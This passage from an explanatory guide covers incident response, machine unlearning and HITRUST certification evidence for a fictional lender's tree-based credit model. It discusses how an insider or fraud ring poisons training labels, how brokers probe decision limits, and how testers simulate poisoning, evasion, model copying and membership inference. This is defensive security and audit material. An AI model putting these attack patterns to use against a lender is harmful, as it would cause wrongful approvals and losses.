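Published response plans are thin on this subject. The Coalition for Secure AI includes a sample playbook for poisoned training data, but it covers only detection: a program scans the data for shifts and odd labels, and a person reviews the result. Elsewhere the framework advises rolling back and, if the incident involved training data, retraining. The lender needs more detailed steps:

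1. *Stop automatic retraining and releases.* Save the current table, the snapshots, the logs and the suspect model before anyone corrects anything.
2. *Return to a known-good version.* The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written for language-model systems, recommends stopping ongoing harm first and keeping containment reversible. The lender switches to the last model trained before the earliest suspicious edit, together with the pipeline that prepared its inputs. If the pipeline has since changed from yearly to monthly income, the old model would otherwise misread every application.
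3. *Find the extent.* Look at every change the suspect account made, then search for the same pattern under other accounts.
4. *Clean the data*, by restoring true values wherever possible.
5. *Retrain and repeat the release procedure*, comparing the new model with the known-good version. A comparison with the poisoned model would make the correction look like a fault.
6. *Review the affected decisions.* The lender can invite the 35 wrongly refused applicants to apply again. It can't simply cancel the 290 loans, but it can check those borrowers' documents and set aside money for losses.

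Deleting the false rows in the fourth step would be a mistake, because the recorded default rate would stay too low. In the earlier group of 10,000 borrowers, relabelling 400 defaults lowered the recorded rate from 10% to 6%. Deleting those 400 rows would leave 600 defaults among 9,600 borrowers, or 6.25%. Only restoring the correct labels would bring the rate back to 10%.

Rolling back can also make scores less accurate, because the known-good version in June is February's model and borrowers may have changed since then. If that model's scores are clearly out of date, loan officers can decide the cases near the limit by hand until the corrected model is ready.

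HITRUST requires organisations to include threats such as poisoning in their incident plans and practice exercises, and to record AI incidents. An exercise should include an actual rollback, because a team may otherwise discover during an incident that nobody kept the old pipeline.

### Why a backup may contain the poison

A backup program copies whatever is in the database, including false labels. The employee made his edits 137 days before the lender noticed. If the lender keeps backups for 90 days, every one of them contains the false labels, and every model trained since 1 March has learned from them.

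HITRUST requires backups of datasets, code, models and settings but doesn't require checking that they are clean. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* recommends backing up "clean training datasets" and validated model versions. It also warns that earlier models may share a newly discovered fault, in which case restoring one would not remove it.

Even a clean backup from January would lack almost five months of legitimate payments and corrections. The lender can restore these by starting from the January copy and using its record of individual changes to replay everything except the employee's edits. The fraud ring is harder to deal with because it made no false edits to undo, so the lender has to identify the ring's loans one by one.

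### Removing a record from a trained model

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove a row's influence from a model already trained on it. *FUTURE* (2025), which presents a method for tree ensembles, divides the training data into rows to forget and rows to keep. The new model should lose the information in the rows to forget and work as well as before on the rows to keep. Ideally, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024), it would be equivalent to a model trained from scratch on only the rows to keep.

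How much work it takes to remove a training row depends on the type of ensemble. In a random forest of 100 trees, about 37 were trained without a given row, so they need no change. In the others, a program can often subtract the row from the counts in the leaf it falls in. Sometimes the program has to rebuild a branch, because the row determined where the tree split. In the seven-loan example, removing the one false row would eliminate two splits. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes *DaRE forests*, which are random forests designed to make such removals efficient.

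Removing a row from boosted trees is harder because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The removal changes the value of the row's leaf in the first tree, which changes the score of every other loan in that leaf and therefore the errors that the second tree corrects. The effect can spread through all 500 trees. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) proposes updating the trees in place, and *SecureCut* (2023) handles deletion when several companies hold different columns of one table. Methods from neural networks don't transfer easily, because they adjust a model in tiny steps, whereas a loan goes either left or right at each split.

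Evidence on removing the effects of poisoned data from a model comes largely from neural networks. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image classifier, assuming that the owner had already found all the poisoned images. The results varied greatly with the attack and its settings. One method preserved accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000. These results are a poor guide to how well such methods would work on boosted trees trained on loan data.

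The owner may find only some of the poisoned rows. Even retraining from scratch then fails, because the new model learns the same trigger from the rows that remain (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). Suppose an attacker planted fifty 37-month loans and the lender finds 35 of them. The other 15 are all still marked "repaid", which is enough for a tree to treat 37-month loans as safe. Schoepf and Foster's method tries to remove a trigger when only some of the poisoned data is known. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

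Unlearning can also create new ways to attack a model. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that people can supply training data designed to be slow and computationally demanding to remove, then request its removal. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists other attacks, including ones that infer what a model's owner has deleted.

Full retraining is a better choice for the lender than unlearning. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* describes retraining as effective but says it needs a lot of computation and the original data. The lender has kept its snapshots, and boosted trees on 200,000 rows should train in minutes. Retraining can also use the corrected labels, whereas unlearning would only remove the 400 false rows and leave the predicted risk at about 6%. A borrower's deletion request can usually wait for the next monthly model, if the law allows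 that delay.

A lender that uses a tabular foundation model without fine-tuning it does not need unlearning to remove a row's influence. The lender corrects or deletes the row in the table and rebuilds any cached copy, and the next prediction no longer depends on the row's old values.

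## Collecting evidence and judging whether the controls work

A lender that has done the work described so far has input checks, query limits, a release procedure and a plan for rolling back a poisoned model. Its engineers may know which of these work, but its brokers, regulator and board have to rely on what others tell them. If the lender wants HITRUST certification, an outside assessor examines the controls and HITRUST reviews the result.

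### How an assessor scores a requirement

HITRUST splits each requirement into elements that an assessor can check one at a time. Its requirement on monitoring for suspicious changes has four: datasets, models, code and configurations. The assessor then rates the lender at five levels. Wipfli's *HITRUST scoring 101* and the assessment firm Schellman give the same weights:

| Level | Weight | What the assessor looks for here |
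|---|---|---|
| Policy | 15% | A rule that someone must watch all four every month |
| Procedure | 20% | Instructions on who does it and how |
| Implemented | 40% | Records that it happened, from a sample where possible |
| Measured | 10% | Figures on how well the monitoring runs |
| Managed | 15% | Proof that the lender dealt with the problems it found |

HITRUST bases the points at each level on the strength of the evidence and on coverage, the share of elements the lender meets. With strong evidence, it awards half the points for coverage of 33–65% and three quarters for 66–89%. Full points require at least 90% coverage.

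Suppose the lender's policy and procedure cover all four elements, but nobody monitors the configurations. Implementation then covers three of the four elements and earns 30 of the 40 points. If the lender keeps no figures, it gets no points for measurement, and none for management because HITRUST doesn't let the managed rating exceed the measured coverage. The total is 15 + 20 + 30 = 65 out of 100.

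This arithmetic weights every element equally. The element the lender missed includes the pipeline's rule for missing incomes, and changing that rule could cause a new model to reject hundreds of good self-employed borrowers.

Some assessments may not use all five levels. A HITRUST product description gives the full name of the i1 as "Implemented, 1-year", for example. The lender should therefore ask its assessor which levels count for its chosen assessment type and what score it needs.

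Sampling can also miss faults. If an assessor checks 25 randomly chosen approvals and finds nothing wrong, up to 11% of all approvals could still be faulty (at 95% confidence). If one of the year's twelve model releases skipped approval, an assessor who samples two releases will miss it five times in six. The lender can easily hand over the records of all twelve, so the assessor can check every release instead.

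A sample is also unreliable if the list it comes from is incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to get a complete inventory of models and compare it with training logs and deployment pipelines before drawing a sample. The guidelines are for generative AI, but this check works just as well for the lender's trees. It would expose a model that somebody trained and released without registering it.

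### One certificate, many models

The AI assessment accompanies a general one, which can be an e1, an i1 or an r2. The number of requirements in an r2 depends on the organisation. The certificate lasts one year with an e1 or i1 and two years with an r2. Some holders also have a check halfway through. For example, FAIR Health, an American organisation that handles protected health data, must pass an interim assessment to keep its certificate. Its last full assessment took about four months.

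The lender would release four new models in that time, and twelve or twenty-four before the certificate expired. The assessor never sees most of the models the certificate covers, so the certificate is mainly evidence of how the lender produces and releases them.

HITRUST also allows some deficiencies, so a lender can hold the certificate even if it falls short on, say, the requirement to check training data. Anyone with a specific concern needs the assessment report as well as the certificate.

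A working group that wrote guidelines for HITRUST's assessors in 2024 recommended that each team understand types of AI model, their weaknesses and how to secure them. It named no professional qualification in AI because the subject was too new. A team that has never assessed an AI system can put a letter on file explaining how it made up for its inexperience, for example through training. The lender should ask whether anyone on the assessor's team has tested a model trained on tables.

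### Inheriting a supplier's results

A company that rents part of its system can sometimes reuse the supplier's assessment, which HITRUST calls inheritance. The supplier must take part in HITRUST's inheritance programme and share an assessment that includes the AI requirements. Frazier & Deeter's *2026 HITRUST® Trust Report* (2026) reports that about 70% of 2025 assessments used inheritance. According to HITRUST (2025), assessors spent 9–23% fewer hours on assessments that used it, depending on the type.

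In its summary, HITRUST lists 21 of the 44 AI requirements as partly inheritable and 4 as fully inheritable. In its notes on the individual requirements, however, it marks 12 as partly inheritable, 13 as fully inheritable and 17 as not inheritable, excluding the two legal requirements. By both counts, a company can inherit 25 requirements, over half of the total, at least in part. The difference affects how much testing remains, because a company has to show its own share of the work for a partly inheritable requirement.

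At least one of the notes looks like a mistake. HITRUST marks the encryption of traffic to and from the model as fully inheritable, but explains that it may be the sole responsibility of the company providing the application. For other requirements, HITRUST gives that as the reason a company can't inherit them. The lender should check the current version of HITRUST's Shared Responsibility Matrix before planning its assessment around these notes.

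Inheritance won't save this lender much work. Of its 40 requirements, the notes mark 13 as fully inheritable and 10 as partly inheritable. But the notes make the model's creator responsible for five of the 13, including the catalogue of data sources and the additional training-data measures. The lender created the model itself, so it can't inherit those five from anyone else.

A lender that rents a tabular foundation model risks relying on the supplier's assessment for data it doesn't cover. The supplier may have checked its pretraining data thoroughly, but every prediction also depends on the lender's labelled loans, which the supplier has never compared with payment records. The lender should use the supplier's result only for the supplier's data, and have an assessor test the labelled loans.

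### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence can show that a control exists, that it operates, or that it makes attacks less successful. Take the limit of three scored versions per applicant in 30 days. The results here are invented:

| Evidence that the limit | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | The written rule and the setting in the prediction service | Someone turns it off on busy days |
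| Operates | A fourth test version fails, and a year of logs shows no unapproved exceptions | Three attempts may be enough for a skilled broker |
| Reduces attack success | Testers get 84 of 200 refused applicants approved with thirty attempts each, but only 18 with three | Another method of attack may do better |

For many ordinary controls, evidence that they are running is nearly enough to show that they work. If the service rejects every log-in without a second factor, a stolen password alone won't open it. Similarly, if it loads only model files with a valid signature, it will reject a file that was altered after signing. But a filter for suspicious training rows can run before every release and log each run without ever catching a poisoned row. To learn whether it works, testers have to plant poisoned rows and check whether the filter finds them.

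HITRUST requires the organisation to run security tests before it deploys a new model, before it significantly changes the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year. The tests must cover threats specific to AI, such as poisoning and model inversion, and the organisation must act on the results. It can't inherit this requirement from a supplier. HITRUST classes the tests as controls that detect problems and support decisions rather than prevent attacks.

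An assessor would take a sample of test reports, check their dates and confirm that the lender dealt with the findings. HITRUST doesn't specify which attacks to run, what the tester should know about the model or how many successful attacks are too many, so a weak test can meet the requirement. In *FraudBench*, ordinary attacks on loan applications produced almost no valid successes, whereas an attack that accounted for the rules produced thousands, so a report based on the ordinary attacks would make the model look very secure.

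### A requirement without a pass mark

HITRUST's requirement for "additional training data measures" shows the gap most clearly. It has four elements: a documented evaluation of whether the measures are needed, a repeat of that evaluation at least every six months, another after incidents, and any measures the organisation considers necessary.

One lender could meet this requirement by writing a page every six months to say that it has considered adversarial training and that its boosted trees don't need it. Another could attack its own model, find that 12% of refused applicants can get approved by changing columns nobody verifies, and retrain until the figure is 4%. An assessor could give both the same score, because each has documented an evaluation and done everything it considered necessary.

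The measured level doesn't distinguish them either. HITRUST's example of a suitable measure is the percentage of the organisation's models that went through the evaluation, and the first lender would report 100%.

One reason to leave the pass mark for robustness unspecified is that no single score would suit models of loans, pump sensors and medical records. Another is that researchers keep finding better attacks. A fixed score could also push companies to train against one published attack and neglect the others.

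NIST takes a different approach in its draft of SA-15(01), under which an organisation is not expected to deploy a model that falls short of the organisation's own quality metrics. The same metrics apply whether the organisation, a separate development group or an outside supplier trained the model. A lender can still choose an easy pass mark, but it has to record the number, so a regulator can ask why it allows 30% when 5% is achievable. Because the deployment rule appears only in NIST's discussion of the control, it may be hard to enforce even after the draft becomes final.

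The lender can combine the two schemes by putting a threshold into its HITRUST evaluation. For example, it could state that extra measures are necessary whenever more than 5% of refused applicants can get approved in the evasion test. The assessor can then compare the test result with that threshold, and the lender fails the fourth element if the result exceeds 5% and it adds no measures.

### An evidence file for the lending model

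The lender can keep its tests in one file, with a row for each threat in its register and another for drift. The lender is fictional, and all thresholds are illustrative.

| Threat | Test | Measure | Acceptance threshold | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker misstates income | Put 200 applications with forged payslips through the normal process | Share approved | At most 5% | Fraud team |
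| Broker resubmits an applicant to find the limit | Search for approvals of 1,000 refused applicants by changing only unverified columns | Share approved within three attempts | At most 5% | Outside tester |
| Employee edits repayment labels | Relabel 400 defaults in a copy of the table | Share found before training | At least 95% | Security team |
| Ring that pays for twelve months, then stops | Add 100 such loans to a copy of the table and retrain | Fall in predicted risk for that kind of applicant | At most 1 percentage point | Data scientist who did not build the model |
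| Intruder replaces the model file | Try to release an unsigned file from an engineer's account | Successful attempts | None | Outside tester |
| Tampered library | Offer the training job harmless packages with wrong hashes | Packages installed | None | Security team |
| Competitor copies the model | Train a copy on the queries one broker may make in a month | Decisions near the limit that the copy gets right, where guessing gives 50% | At most 70% | Outside tester |
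| Person who wants to know whether someone borrowed | Run the likelihood-ratio attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives, and highest confirmed AUC for one borrower | 0.3% and 0.9 | Privacy team |
| Drift | Replay old loans with early missed payments doubled in one score band | Time until an alert | Four months | Risk team |

The lender can derive a threshold from what a failure would cost. Suppose it refuses 1,500 applicants a month, and 20% of them would default at a loss of $6,000 each. If brokers got 5% of these applicants approved, the lender would wrongly approve 75 a month, of whom 15 would default, and lose about $90,000. If that is too much, the lender can lower the threshold or verify another column. This estimate is a worst case because it assumes that every broker attacks as well as the tester.

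The conclusion depends on the number of trials as well as the result. If a tester tries 100 applications and gets 3 approved, the true rate could be as high as 7.6% (at 95% confidence), so the lender can't conclude that it has met the 5% threshold. If 30 of 1,000 applications are approved, the observed rate is still 3%, but the upper bound falls to about 4% and the lender passes.

Whoever runs a test should know how the control works, as a dishonest insider would. When the security team relabels defaults as a test, it should include some whose new labels the payment records don't obviously contradict, because an employee who knows about the comparison would choose these harder cases. The lender should run the inexpensive tests on every monthly model and the others once a year or after a major change. The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to confirm that the company retested any model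 it repaired after a failed test, under attack where relevant.

The ring's row will probably fail. In the earlier example, 100 such loans lowered the predicted risk from 10% to 6.7%, more than three times the allowed change. None of the checks on training data would catch these loans, because they really were repaid on time. The lender should record the failure, name another safeguard, such as a cap on the size of a customer's second loan, and have someone senior accept the remaining risk. An outsider has more reason to trust a file that records a failure like this than one in which everything passes.

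### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

Breach rates among companies that already hold HITRUST certificates are another kind of evidence. HITRUST's *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026), which covers four years, reports that 99.62% of certified environments had no breach in 2025, while surveys suggest that over 40% of organisations have had one. The two earlier reports put the figure for certified environments at 99.36% and then 99.41%.

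The two sides of this comparison measure different things. A certified environment may be one system in a large company, and a breach elsewhere in the company wouldn't count against that environment. The 99.62% covers a single year, whereas an organisation that "has experienced" a breach may have had it in any year. HITRUST's *2025 Trust Report* (2025) describes its figure as the share of environments "not reporting" a data-related breach, so an environment whose breach went unnoticed or unreported would count as breach-free.

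Some breaches also take a long time to emerge. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) counted 4,080 separate breaches in the notices that American authorities published in 2025. The largest was the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which affected 192.7 million people. The company issued its final notice twenty months later.

Selection could explain much of the remaining gap. Suppose 500 careful companies each have a 1% chance of a breach each year, and 500 careless ones each have a 10% chance. If 100 of the careful companies get a certificate that changes nothing about their security, their breach rate will still be 1%. The other 900 companies will have about 54 breaches, a rate of 6%. The certificate would appear to cut the breach rate by five sixths, even though it prevented no breaches. A fairer study would compare the same companies before and after certification,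 or companies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed.

HITRUST (2026) also reports that none of the 50 most significant American healthcare breaches in 2025 occurred in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of healthcare systems are certified. If certification made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 36% with 2% of systems certified, and about 0.5% with 10% certified.

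None of these headline figures reports predictive models, or AI systems of any kind, separately. HITRUST's AI specification draws on sources from September 2024, so at least the first two years of the record are older than the AI certification. A complete count of data breaches would still leave out most of the lender's register. For example, if an employee poisons the labels and the model approves the wrong people for four months, no customer data has leaked and nobody has to send a breach notice.

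TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports HITRUST's claim that its AI certification covered over 97% of the adversarial AI techniques observed that quarter. A technique presumably counts as covered if at least one requirement addresses it, so coverage is evidence that controls exist, but not that they work. For example, rounding a model's scores is a control against model copying, but attackers can still copy a logistic regression from rounded scores.

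### Is certification worth the trouble?

The best argument for certification is that most companies fail at basic security controls. IBM's breach research found that the great majority of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. An assessor who checks access reviews, logs and backups would catch many of these failures, and for these controls, evidence of operation is valuable. Certification also sets deadlines, without which a busy lender may keep postponing its review of who can edit the loan table.

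HITRUST (2026) argues that schemes that let organisations define their own controls produce uneven security and results that are hard to compare. HITRUST sets the requirements itself, reviews every assessment centrally and runs more than 220 automated checks on each. This helps brokers and investors who would otherwise each have to audit the lender, and makes it harder for a friendly assessor to pass a client without proper scrutiny.

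Certification can be criticized for giving documents almost as much credit as working controls. Where all five levels count, a lender gets 35 points for a requirement if it has a perfect policy and procedure but never carries them out, and 40 if its control works perfectly but nothing is written down. The second score can be slightly higher if the assessor gives credit for an unwritten policy. Written instructions are useful because a control that only one engineer knows is lost when that engineer leaves. But a company short of time may find it easier to gain points by improving its documents than by testing attacks on its own model.

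Some requirements call only for a document. HITRUST's *Rubric Scoring* gives the example of an organisation that decides against encryption and must document its reasons and its acceptance of the risk. The training-data requirement is similar, because the organisation decides for itself what it needs. HITRUST therefore has the same weakness on robustness to attack that it criticises in other schemes.

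The certificate is probably worth having for the databases, servers and accounts around the model, especially if it is an i1 or r2. It is poor evidence that the model resists evasion or poisoning, and the lender shouldn't offer it as such. A broker or regulator who relies on the certificate should ask which systems it covers, which results the lender inherited and where the lender lost points, then ask for the evidence file.
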